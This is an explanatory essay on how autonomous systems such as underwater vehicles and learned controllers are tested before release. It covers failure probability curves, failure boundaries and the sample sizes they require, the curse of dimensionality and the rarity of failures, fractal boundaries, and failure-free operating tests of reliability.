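# Testing autonomous systems before release: why failure boundaries are hard to find and how resilience is measured

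## What is tested and what failure, boundary and resilience mean

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that pursue a goal without a person steering them step by step, such as underwater vehicles that survey the seabed, driverless taxis and software agents that book travel. Before releasing such a system, its developers need evidence of how it will behave, and they get most of it by running the system under chosen conditions, usually in simulation first and then in the field. They want to know under which conditions it fails, how often it will fail in use, and how well it copes when conditions change. A single measure rarely covers all three, and testers who disagree about methods are often measuring different things.

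### Autonomy and the black box

An automated system executes instructions fixed in advance. NASA's example is the A-Train, a group of Earth-observing satellites that follow the same orbital track. An autonomous system governs itself. To do this, Gorman and Payne (2019) write in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, it must observe (sense events and turn them into abstract descriptions), orient itself (keep track of internal and external conditions) and decide (select among possible actions in light of its objectives and limits). Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, prefers to define autonomy by results, so that a system is autonomous if it can achieve its goals under uncertainty, by whatever means.

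Feedback matters to a tester because it can make an autonomous system fail even when every component works. The system senses a disturbance and reacts, and its reaction changes what it senses next. A program that follows a set procedure from its starting conditions cannot respond to a disturbance, so Gorman and Payne accept a static diagram of component faults as an adequate account of its reliability.

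Testers call the system they examine the system under test, and they usually treat it as a black box. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a black box as a system whose internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A neural network with billions of parameters is a black box even to the people who trained it. To test a black box, the tester sets the conditions, runs the system and observes the outcome.

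### Where the randomness comes from

The same test can give different outcomes when it is run twice. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) attributes this to sensor error, the environment, and random steps in the vehicles' decision-making software.

Mullins and colleagues developed their own simulation at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), with plenty of sensor error and a changing environment. The simulated vehicle must explore two survey areas, avoid an obstacle and a forbidden zone, and reach a recovery point. Its sonar can detect the obstacle, but the forbidden zone exists only as coordinates on a map. To avoid the zone, the vehicle relies on an inertial navigation system, which infers position from the vehicle's own motion and drifts over time. Random changes in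 the current also push the vehicle around. The team generated 40,000 scenarios and ran each one ten times. For one scenario, they show three runs in which the vehicle followed much the same path but the outcomes differed: one was a complete success, one stayed safe but failed the mission, and one finished the mission but broke a safety rule.

Small errors can also change a decision. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018), a doctoral dissertation on the same simulation, describes a scenario in which the vehicle was equally likely to return safely or hit an obstacle on the way back. A slight error in the position estimate was enough to change the software's calculation of whether the fuel would last, and therefore when the vehicle turned back.

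A lift dispatcher examined in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) is the clearest example of random steps in software. Its simulator is deterministic, but the dispatcher assigns lifts to passengers with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random candidate solutions and improves them by random mutation and recombination. The same day of passenger traffic can therefore produce different assignments. A robot arm in the same study is just as variable because the model that controls it, GR00T N1.7, turns freshly sampled noise into movements. From the same starting position, the arm may grasp an object on one run and miss it on the next.

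Some of the randomness comes from the test equipment. Valle and colleagues also tested a small wheeled rover, whose results varied mainly because of the simulator's physics engine, fluctuating image-processing times and message delays. Testers call such unstable results flaky, and they are common. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) summarises work by Osikowicz and colleagues, who found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky. A better simulator would remove some of this variation, but some would remain in the field, and a tester cannot tell the two apart from pass and fail results alone.

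### Failure and its probability

Mullins gives the example of an underwater vehicle that must place a sensor on a target and fails its mission if the sensor lands more than 50 metres away. Stronger currents increase the average placement error, and individual runs vary around that average. As the current grows from 3 to 7 metres per second, the vehicle's chance of failing rises from 0 to 1. These figures are hypothetical, but Mullins found the same pattern in the APL simulation in how close the vehicle came to a forbidden zone.

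Failure here depends on a limit that someone chose. In two nearly identical runs, one sensor lands 49 metres off target and another lands 51 metres off, but only the second run counts as a failure. Corso and colleagues define failure in general as any violation of the specification, so what counts as a failure depends largely on whoever writes the specification. Relaxing the limit to 70 metres removes many failures without any change to the vehicle.

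The test space is the set of all conditions that the tester can vary. In the sensor example it has one dimension, the speed of the current, and each test is one point x along it. The 40,000 APL scenarios varied five quantities: the start time, and the latitude and longitude of both the obstacle and the forbidden zone. Conditions that the tester leaves out either stay fixed at one value, which narrows what the results cover, or change uncontrolled and add to the randomness.

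Because outcomes vary, the tester can attach to each point only a failure probability, p(x): the chance that the system fails on a single run under conditions x. Some made-up numbers bring the sensor example close to the curve that Mullins describes. Suppose the average error is 10 metres for every metre per second of current, and single runs scatter around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 metres. Then

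p(x) = Φ((10x − 50) / 10) = Φ(x − 5),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At 3 metres per second the vehicle fails about 2% of the time, at 4 about 16%, at 5 half the time, and at 7 about 98%. Better navigation would reduce the scatter and steepen the curve. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, the whole climb from 2% to 98% takes place between 4.6 and 5.4 metres per second.

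### The failure boundary

If a system is deterministic, p(x) is 0 or 1 at every point, and the failure boundary separates the points where it is 0 from those where it is 1. In one APL scenario, shifting an obstacle by 0.01 on the map's scale made the difference between a collision and a safe decision to turn back. Two nearly identical tests with different outcomes form a boundary pair. Mullins requires each test in the pair to be the other's nearest neighbour among tests with the other outcome, and the distance between them to be below a set limit.

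Chance blurs the line. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, argue that it is unrealistic to treat any region of the test space as wholly safe or wholly unsafe, and that testers should set the boundary by a probability threshold. Writing c for the threshold, the failure boundary is the set

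{x : p(x) = c}.

Where p(x) jumps past c without ever equalling it, as in a deterministic system, the boundary is the place of the jump.

The boundary depends heavily on the threshold c, so a boundary speed means little unless c is also given. In the worked example, the boundary lies at 5 metres per second for c = 0.5, at about 3.4 for c = 0.05 and at about 2.7 for c = 0.01. An engineer studying how the vehicle fails may prefer c = 0.5, while an operator deciding when to launch will want a much lower value.

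Mullins and colleagues regard a sharp boundary as desirable because it indicates resilience and helps an engineer isolate the cause of a change in behaviour. But a sharp boundary gives no warning before failure. With the 2-metre scatter, the vehicle succeeds more than 99% of the time at 4.5 metres per second and fails more than 99% of the time at 5.5.

### The overall failure rate

A map of the boundary carries no information about how often each condition occurs. For that the tester needs the operational profile, π(x). Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, define it as a probability density over inputs, which describes how likely each x is to come next in actual use. They then integrate over the inputs that an image classifier gets wrong, weighting each by the profile. A classifier is either right or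 wrong on a given image. For a system whose outcomes vary, p(x) takes the place of that yes or no, and the overall failure rate is

∫ p(x) π(x) dx.

For vehicles in continuous use, operators usually state the rate per mile or per hour.

Zhao and colleagues compute their integral by dividing the input space into small cells, multiplying the failure rate in each cell by the share of use that falls there, and adding the results. Two systems can have the same overall failure rate but fail under different conditions, so the rate doesn't determine the failure boundary. For example, suppose vehicles A and B operate in waters that are calm 99% of the time and have strong currents 1% of the time. Vehicle A fails on 1% of its runs in both conditions, while vehicle B never fails in calm water and always fails in strong currents. Both have an overall failure rate of 1%.

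| | Fails in calm water | Fails in strong currents | Overall rate, strong currents 1% of the time | Overall rate, strong currents 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| System B | 0% | 100% | 1% | 10% |

The sum is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 for A and 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for B. A tester who draws conditions at random from the profile and records only pass or fail cannot distinguish A from B. Over 100 independent tests, A and B each have a 37% chance of showing no failure.

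B's failure boundary lies where calm water gives way to strong current, while A has no boundary at any useful threshold because its failure probability is 1% in all conditions. An operator can therefore prevent all of B's failures by never launching it in a strong current, but the same rule would not help A. A second attempt would cut A's failures to one in 10,000 if the two attempts are independent, whereas B would fail again in the same current. If the operator moves both vehicles to rougher waters, A's past failure rate still applies, but B's becomes badly misleading. The overall failure rate can be calculated from p(x) and π(x), but the rate alone is not enough to work out p(x).

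### Three senses of resilience

Engineers use "resilience" to mean several properties that tests must measure separately. In their 2019 APL definition, Mullins and colleagues use it to mean breadth, a vehicle's capacity to "reliably perform its mission across a wide range of changing and uncertain environments". It can also mean margin, which is how far a system is from failing, such as the gap between a typical placement error and the 50-metre limit. A third meaning is recovery, the return of performance after a disturbance, which Gorman and Payne measure by how much operating capacity comes back and how fast.

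A system can have one of these properties without the others. B may have an ample margin in calm water, yet A works across a wider range of currents. Neither vehicle's figures measure recovery, because the verdict at the end of a run is the same whether the vehicle avoided trouble or got into trouble and recovered.

### Five views of what to measure

Testers hold five main views of what to measure, and each would lead to a different test programme for the sensor-placing vehicle. In the oldest and simplest view, the tester runs the vehicle for a long time in ordinary conditions and counts missed placements per mission or per hour, which directly estimates the overall failure rate. Mullins would instead map the failure boundary in simulation, using search algorithms that concentrate the tests around the currents where the vehicle begins to fail.

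Counting and mapping both require many tests when a system almost never fails, so some testers search for rare failures deliberately. Corso and colleagues divide that work into finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure. Mathematical proof is a more demanding standard. An engineer would try to establish a region of guaranteed safety by proving that below a certain current, no disturbance within stated limits can push the error past 50 metres. These approaches overlap in practice, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers the search for failures, the estimation of their probability and formal proof within one framework.

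The remaining view puts resilience first. Gorman and Payne argue that reliability figures for autonomous systems must account for how a system detects a disturbance, responds to it and recovers. A tester who wanted to measure breadth, margin and resilience would record the range of currents in which the vehicle can work, how many metres it has to spare in each, and how long it takes to get back on course after a sudden surge.

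## Why failure boundaries are hard to find

A tester could find the sensor-placing vehicle's failure boundary in about a dozen runs if the current were the only condition that mattered and the vehicle always did the same thing in the same current. Suppose the vehicle succeeds at 0 metres per second and fails at 10. The tester tries 5. If the vehicle fails, the boundary lies between 0 and 5, and the next run is at 2.5. Each run halves the interval, so ten runs narrow it to about one centimetre per second.

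This procedure, which programmers call bisection, works only under conditions that autonomous systems rarely meet. Every run must give a reliable result. The tester must have a single quantity to vary and must already have seen a failure. As that quantity varies, the system must change from success to failure only once, and the point of change must not move during the search.

### How many runs a single point needs

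Near the boundary of a noisy system, one run is little better than a coin toss. Sooner or later a tester who bisects will get an unlucky answer and discard the half of the interval that contains the boundary. The remedy is to repeat the test at each point and estimate p(x) from the share of runs that fail. With n independent runs, the 95% margin of error on that estimate is roughly w = 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), so the tester needs

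n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / w².

The number of runs needed is largest at p = 0.5, where a margin of 0.05 takes 385 runs and a margin of 0.01 takes about 9,600. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so making it five times smaller takes 25 times as many runs.

Mullins ran each of the 40,000 APL scenarios ten times, which gives a margin of error of about 0.31 at p = 0.5. If five of the ten runs fail, the true failure probability could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Ten runs can show that a scenario's outcome is unpredictable, but they are seldom enough to show which side of a threshold its failure probability falls on. At 385 runs per scenario, the study would have needed 15.4 million runs instead of 400,000.

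An error in p(x) causes an error in the boundary's position, which is larger where the curve is flatter. In the worked example with a 10-metre scatter, p(x) rises by about 0.4 for each extra metre per second around the midpoint, so a margin of 0.05 in p(x) locates the boundary to within about 0.13 metres per second. With a 2-metre scatter, the curve is five times steeper and the same 385 runs locate the boundary to within 0.03 metres per second. The boundary for c = 0.01 is harder to locate because the curve is nearly flat there. About 1,500 runs would estimate the failure probability at that point to within 0.005, but the boundary speed would still be uncertain by about 0.2 metres per second.

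Testers can reduce the number of runs they need by pooling results from neighbouring points. This is one use of a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the outcome of tests not yet run. Pooling relies on p(x) changing gradually, so it can mislead where the system's behaviour changes abruptly.

### What noise does to a search

Most testers prefer an adaptive search to spreading their runs evenly. An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose each new test, so it concentrates on places where the outcome seems to change. Mullins measured how noise affects such a search by running it on an artificial two-dimensional function with known boundaries. He compared it with a Sobol design, a fixed pattern that fills the space evenly.

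The first kind of noise blurred the boundaries. A sample on the boundary had a 50% chance of showing the wrong outcome, and that chance fell with distance along a bell curve whose width Mullins varied from 0 to 0.4. (For comparison, a sample counted as on the boundary if it was within 0.1 of the centre line.) Moderate blurring did little harm to the adaptive search, but its performance gradually got worse as the width increased. At a width of 0.35 it had lost its advantage and scattered its samples much as the Sobol design did. Mullins considers this appropriate, because by then the blurred regions overlapped and the whole space was largely noise, which left little for a search to exploit.

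Random failures spread across the whole space harmed the adaptive search more. Mullins gave every sample the same chance of showing a wrong outcome, and the search's performance dropped steeply as that chance rose from 0 to 10%. This happened because the search looks for neighbouring tests with different outcomes, and a stray failure deep inside a safe region differs from all its neighbours. The search still found the boundaries better than the Sobol design did.

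Such false alarms can outnumber real boundary pairs even when each run has only a 1% chance of showing the wrong outcome. For example, a system with two outcomes might be tested on a grid of 32 by 32 points with a straight boundary across the middle. Of the 1,984 pairs of adjacent points, 32 straddle the boundary. At a 1% rate of wrong outcomes, about 2% of the remaining pairs will disagree by accident, producing about 39 false boundary pairs. At 10%, about 18% will disagree, producing about 350. Vehicle A, with its uniform 1% failure rate and no useful boundary, would still produce many apparent boundary pairs. Running both tests in each apparent pair again exposes most of the false ones but requires more runs.

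### When the score hides the change

Noise can also lead a tester to the wrong boundary. In the APL simulation, many of the scenarios whose pass/fail scores varied most between repeated runs were uninteresting, although Mullins had at first thought it reasonable to look for boundaries there. The survey areas were deliberately small, so drift in the position estimate made the vehicle clip the edge of an area on one run and just miss it on the next. The score changed even though the vehicle followed practically the same path.

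Scenario 35775, the case described earlier in which a slight position error decided when the vehicle turned for home, was different. Mullins traced the change to the tide. In this simulation the current peaked between 2 and 3 a.m. When a mission met that peak, the vehicle aborted the mission and turned back, so its closest distance to the survey area jumped. At other times it almost always reached the area or came very near it.

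The pass/fail score for the mission varied less at Scenario 35775 than in other parts of the test space, so a search guided by that score would have missed it, but the variance of the closest distance spiked there. The pass/fail score doesn't record how far a run ended from the limit, so a vehicle that misses the survey area by a few metres gets the same score as one that turns back long before reaching it.

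Mullins concludes that continuous measures might be a better guide for a search. But the tester must still decide which measures to record, and the number of candidate boundaries grows quickly as the scoring becomes more detailed. Scoring a mission on success and safety gives four possible outcomes, with six kinds of boundary between them. An artificial example in the dissertation, with twelve scores arranged in three levels, divides the same two-dimensional space into 4 regions at the coarsest level and 27 at the finest, which allows up to 351 pairings. Most of those transitions would be of no interest, and it is hard to know beforehand which ones will matter.

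### How conditions multiply

The failure boundary is a point when one test condition varies, a curve when two vary, and a surface when three vary. In general, it has one dimension fewer than the test space. Bisection is a poor way to map the boundary when two or more conditions vary, because each search finds only one crossing along one line.

Mullins also built a harder version of the underwater mission with 18 variable parameters, including the start time, the timing of a transmission window and the positions of a forbidden region and five obstacles. Trying every combination of ten values per parameter would require 10¹⁸ tests, or about 32 billion years at one test per second. Even a search that tested only points on the boundary would take too long, because the boundary would be a 17-dimensional surface with something like 10¹⁷ points at the same resolution.

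Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Liu and Feng (2022) give the general form in the preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. If all we know about a function of d variables is that it is Lipschitz, meaning its value cannot change faster than some fixed rate, then approximating it to within an error ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations on a grid. The sensor-placing vehicle's p(x) is Lipschitz, but a deterministic system's p(x) is not, because it jumps from 0 to 1. For a deterministic system, the grid can at best show which cells contain the jump.

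Mullins submitted a million runs of the 18-parameter mission to a computing cluster using a Sobol design, and about 850,000 gave valid results. A full grid with two values per parameter needs 262,144 tests and one with three values needs 387 million, so that many runs would be enough to test a low and a high setting of each condition in every combination, but far too few to add a third. The tests are therefore far apart. By Mullins's figures, even two tests 0.01 apart on the normalised scale can differ by 27 minutes in start time, or by 457 metres in the position of an obstacle, in an operating area three kilometres across. If one succeeds and the other fails, an engineer will struggle to say which difference was responsible.

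The count of 10¹⁸ is a worst case, however, because it assumes that every parameter matters and that all of them interact. In the APL mission, the start time had a strong effect because it determined the tide, while the position of a minor obstacle usually had a weak effect. If only four of the 18 parameters affected the boundary, 10,000 tests would cover every combination of them at ten values each. But it is hard to find out which four matter, because a parameter that is irrelevant in most of the space may be decisive in a small part of it. For example, an obstacle has no effect unless it lies on the vehicle's path.

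### Rarity

Bisection starts from one success and one failure, and a failure may be hard to find in a system close to release. Suppose a failure region fills one millionth of the test space. A tester who draws 850,000 tests at random has a 43% chance of missing it, and a tester who hits it will probably find only one or two failures.

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) use the term "curse of rarity" for the effect that the scarcity of safety-critical events has on machine learning. At each step of training a neural network, an algorithm calculates how each example in a batch should change the network's parameters, then averages the results to estimate the gradient, the direction of improvement. Suppose ordinary driving contributes nothing to the gradient on average, and all the useful information comes from safety-critical events, which occur with probability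 P. If P = 10⁻⁶ and each batch has 1,000 examples, only about one batch in a thousand contains a critical event, and the rest contribute only noise.

Liu and Feng compare the variance of this ordinary estimate with that of an estimate that keeps only the contributions of critical events. They define rarity as r = −log₁₀ P and prove that the ordinary variance is at least 10^r times larger, or at least a million times larger for a one-in-a-million event. The proof assumes that the size of an example's contribution doesn't depend on whether the example is critical. They think this holds approximately at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. They describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but rarity here is a logarithm, so an event that is ten times rarer makes the variance at least ten times larger.

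Testers face this problem when they train a model to predict where a system will fail. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a network to estimate the probability of failure from each starting state, which is p(x). They warn that successes may outnumber failures by more than a million to one. With such data, a model that always predicts success is right 99.9999% of the time but useless for finding failures. They therefore fill each training batch with equal numbers of failures and successes. This stops the model from ignoring failures, but it can't add any that haven't been observed. According to Liu and Feng, rebalancing and similar methods can usually handle ratios below about 1,000 to one.

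Near misses help locate the failure boundary because they lie close to it on the safe side and are more common than crashes. In their 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng point out that training on crashes alone may not work, because a model also needs examples of dangerous situations in which the vehicle avoided a crash.

As a system improves, its failures become rarer, leaving testers with less data from which to learn about the remaining ones. Importance sampling, a standard answer to rarity, tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then reweights the results, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, as Liu and Feng note. Deep learning, by contrast, copes well with many variables but badly with rare events. The APL experiments provide little evidence about either form of rarity, because Mullins deliberately gave the simulated vehicle poor decision-making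 so that successes and failures would be more evenly mixed.

### Folded boundaries

Bisection also relies on success giving way to failure only once. A boundary can be folded so finely that success and failure alternate many times, and more alternations appear at every level of magnification. The theory of such boundaries comes from the study of chaos. When a system can settle into one of several final states, each final state is called an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it are its basin. For a tester, the final states might be "walking" and "fallen over", and the line between their basins is a failure boundary.

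Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that nonlinear systems with several attractors commonly need very accurate starting conditions before anyone can reliably predict the final state. They also gave a way to measure how accurate. *Basins of Attraction* (2025), a survey of such systems, describes the procedure. Draw a small ball of radius ε around a starting point and run the system from several places inside it. If they lead to different final states, the point is uncertain. Repeat this over many points and call the uncertain fraction f(ε). Then shrink ε and see how f falls. Close to the boundary the relation is a power law,

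f(ε) ∝ ε^α, with α = D − d,

where D is the dimension of the space and d the dimension of the boundary. A smooth boundary has one dimension fewer than the space, so α = 1, and halving the error in the starting point halves the uncertain fraction. A fractal boundary is so crumpled that its dimension lies between D − 1 and D, which makes α less than 1. *Basins of Attraction* gives the example of a two-dimensional map whose boundary has a measured dimension of 1.8, so that α = 0.2.

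The exponent makes an enormous practical difference. Dividing the uncertain fraction by k takes k^(1/α) times the precision.

| Exponent α | Extra precision needed to halve the uncertain fraction | Extra precision needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smooth) | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

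Suppose a tester can place a vehicle to within a metre, and at that precision the outcome is uncertain for 20% of starting points. With an exponent of α = 0.1, reducing that share to 10% would require placing the vehicle to within a millimetre. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024), a study of simple mathematical models of neurons, reports an even lower exponent of about 0.07.

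In the field, a folded boundary looks like noise. Even if the system is deterministic, repeated runs will land on different folds and give different results if the tester cannot reproduce the starting point precisely enough. The tester can measure only an intermediate p(x) across a broad band. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how often the vehicle will fail, since p(x) already averages over the folds, but it does matter to an engineer who hopes to shrink the band with better sensors. Halving the error halves the band when α = 1, but shrinks it by only about 7% when α = 0.1.

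### How often robots and controllers have folded boundaries

McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) expected fractal boundaries to be common in typical dynamical systems. The evidence that robots and learned controllers have them is limited, and nearly all of it comes from simulation.

The clearest case is a walking machine with no controller. In *Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking*, Obayashi, Aoi and colleagues (2014) analysed a model with two rigid legs joined at the hip, which walks down a gentle slope under gravity. Earlier researchers had found that the region of starting states that lead to steady walking is small, thin and fractal-like. Obayashi and colleagues explained its shape by working backwards from the states that allow at least one step, which form a thin strip. Each further step the model must take makes new cuts in this region. To take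 two steps, the model must start in the strip and land in it again, and the starting states that do so form a V inside the strip. For three steps the V has a slit in it, and for eight the slits have multiplied into stripes.

The thinness comes from the upright posture. A leg balanced over its foot is an inverted pendulum, so any small lean grows exponentially. Obayashi and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism is present in walking generally, including in two-legged robots. Unlike the model, though, a robot with a controller corrects its lean, so the fractal shape found in the model may not apply to the robot.

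Learned controllers can themselves introduce chaos. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) trained controllers for seven simulated tasks using three leading methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. They then made tiny changes to the starting state and measured how fast the paths drew apart. In one walking task, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees put the simulated body on a visibly different path after 50 steps and considerably changed the total reward. All three methods produced chaotic motion in the four walking and running tasks. The motion was not chaotic when the controllers took no action, so the controllers caused the chaos.

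Young and Pugeault describe the result as a fractal return surface, meaning that the total reward jumps up and down however closely the starting states are spaced. This resembles a folded failure boundary but does not establish one, because they measured reward on a continuous scale, set no threshold between success and failure, and did not estimate α. Their results also show that chaos need not lead to failure. In the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, one of the three methods produced chaotic motion but stable rewards, because the pole and cart moved unpredictably within a region where every state was good.

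In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) found fractal patterns in small neural networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku by repeatedly updating a hidden state. They varied the initial hidden state and recorded how long the network took to settle on a solution. On hard puzzles, a tiny change could make the process orders of magnitude longer because some paths lingered near answers that were almost right. In the cases they describe, all the paths eventually reach the same solution, so the pattern is in the time taken. But if a tester set a time limit, the pattern would become a fractal boundary between success and failure.

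So legged machines, and learned controllers on difficult tasks, could plausibly have folded boundaries. None of these studies measured the exponent for a pass/fail boundary on a physical robot. A tester who sees a wide band of mixed results has more reason to suspect ordinary noise than a folded boundary, and can check by sampling the band at finer and finer spacing in a deterministic simulator, where a smooth boundary will soon appear as a single clean line.

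### Boundaries that belong to the task

Some failures would happen to any system. In the 18-parameter APL mission, the vehicle's top speed was 3 metres per second, the same as the peak tidal current, so no software could have driven it against the tide at its peak. A search for failure boundaries finds conditions that make the mission impossible as readily as conditions where the software makes a mistake, and pass and fail results look the same in both cases.

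*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool for determining whether a failure comes from the system or from the task it was given. AIProbe generates varied environments and tasks, and gives each task to both the system under test and an independent planner. The planner can take the same actions as the system but shares none of its internal model. It searches in the simulator for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal safely, however inefficient. AIProbe attributes a failure to the system if the planner succeeds at the same task, and to the task if no safe plan exists.

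In one example, an agent must reach a goal square on a grid without stepping on lava. In some layouts, lava blocks every route, so even an agent with a perfect model can only go round in circles, and more training would not help. In others, a safe route exists, but an agent steps into the lava because its model contains no information about it. More training would help in these layouts.

A safe plan found by AIProbe's planner proves that the task was possible, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it was impossible, because the planner explores only to a limited depth and might miss a plan that exists. The method also assumes a deterministic simulator. In a noisy one, a plan that worked once might fail on the next attempt, so the tester would have to compare the system's p(x) with the planner's, which would again take 385 runs per point.

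An operator deciding whether to launch cares only whether the mission will fail, not whether better software could prevent the failure. A developer, however, needs to know which parts of the boundary better software could move, and a tester with a limited budget wants to avoid spending it on cases that no software could pass. Some of these cases are easy to remove. Mullins discarded runs with nonsensical settings, such as an obstacle placed on top of the recovery point, and these account for most or all of the 150,000 runs missing from the Sobol set.

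### Boundaries that move

Whatever a tester learns about a boundary applies to one version of the system. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an idea of how far a new version can shift it. The study compares two learned controllers on the same simulated laboratory system, one trained on a simplified linear model and the other on the fuller model of the system itself. From the same 80,979 starting states, the first controller stabilised the system in 20% of cases and the second in 57%. At least 37% of the starting states therefore changed from failure to success or the reverse. (The percentages depend on how the experimenters chose the starting states, which they gathered around points already known to work.)

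Those controllers were trained quite differently, but even a slight update to a single controller's parameters can change its performance sharply. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) starts from this common observation and shows that performance, plotted against the parameters, can be fractal even when nothing in the system or its environment is random. When it is, the size of an update is a poor guide to how much retesting the controller needs.

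Retraining from scratch may be even less predictable. In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility in deep learning*, Ly and Gong (2025) applied the method of Grebogi and colleagues to training itself, treating a neural network's initial parameters as the starting point and the trained network as the final state. For a tiny network with four parameters, they measured an exponent of 0.08, which means that halving the uncertainty about the result would require specifying the initial parameters almost 10,000 times more precisely. For a representative larger network, an image classifier, the exponent was indistinguishable from zero over ten orders of magnitude. Networks with different parameters can still behave alike, but Ly and Gong also found near-zero exponents for the networks' behaviour. They studied image and text classifiers, and retrained vehicle controllers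 may not vary as widely. Even so, a developer who retrains a controller with the same data and settings has no guarantee of getting the same failure boundary.

Test suites become less useful as the system they test changes. Yang and colleagues report that test scenarios prepared with one system often work poorly on another with a different design or behaviour. A tester can rerun the old boundary pairs on the new version. If the two tests in a pair repeatedly give different outcomes, a boundary still runs between them, and checking this takes far less work than finding the pair did. But if an update has created a failure region in a part of the test space that used to be safe, the tester will have no old pairs there to rerun.

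## The case for counting failures over long operation

A tester who wants only the overall failure rate can avoid most of these difficulties by running the system in ordinary use and counting its failures. The precision of the estimate depends on how many failures occur, not on how many conditions vary, so a mission with 18 parameters needs no more runs than a mission with one. Folded boundaries don't make the estimate worse either. Ordinary use also includes conditions that nobody thought to simulate, and they occur at their true frequencies.

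Operating conditions have to be realistic because the failure rate depends on them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that the same program can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. Advocates of counting conclude that a claim about reliability must rest on operation under realistic conditions, although the amount of operation required is a difficulty. Other evidence can strengthen the claim but can't replace that operation.

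### The length of a failure-free test

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per mile, and what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. Its chance of completing n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the tester chooses n so that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

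e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r.

The test must therefore be about three times as long as the average distance between failures at the rate the tester wants to rule out. The same formula works for hours, flights or demands on an emergency system.

Testing the most critical software this way would take impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a typical aviation requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a failure to 114 years. The paper makes an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second,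 a million years of operation can be tested in about 16 months. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so tests of that length would save no time.

### Why other evidence does not shorten the test

Even if fixing faults keeps improving a program at the same rate, testing can take too long to reach the aviation target. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the results of an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures reached the target after 23 fixes, but faults would be so rare by then that the 23rd fault alone would take an average of 340,000 years to appear.

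The reliability gained from redundancy is also hard to confirm by testing. Suppose three teams each write their own version of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But the teams may misunderstand the same part of the specification, which would make their versions fail together more often. If joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none, and a tester who assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

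Littlewood and Strigini examined the other evidence that engineers commonly offer. Software can't be overloaded to show that it will survive normal use, as a mechanical part can, because it has no comparable scale of stress and a tiny change in input can produce a completely different output. A developer's good record helps only a little. If each project has the same unknown chance of meeting its target, and all values of that chance are equally plausible at first, then after n successes in n projects the next will succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure after ten successes out of ten.

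They also asked what a clean test record implies about the future. Treat every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

With no other evidence, a tester who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failing can give it even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing. To give it even odds of running for a billion hours without failing, the tester would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours.

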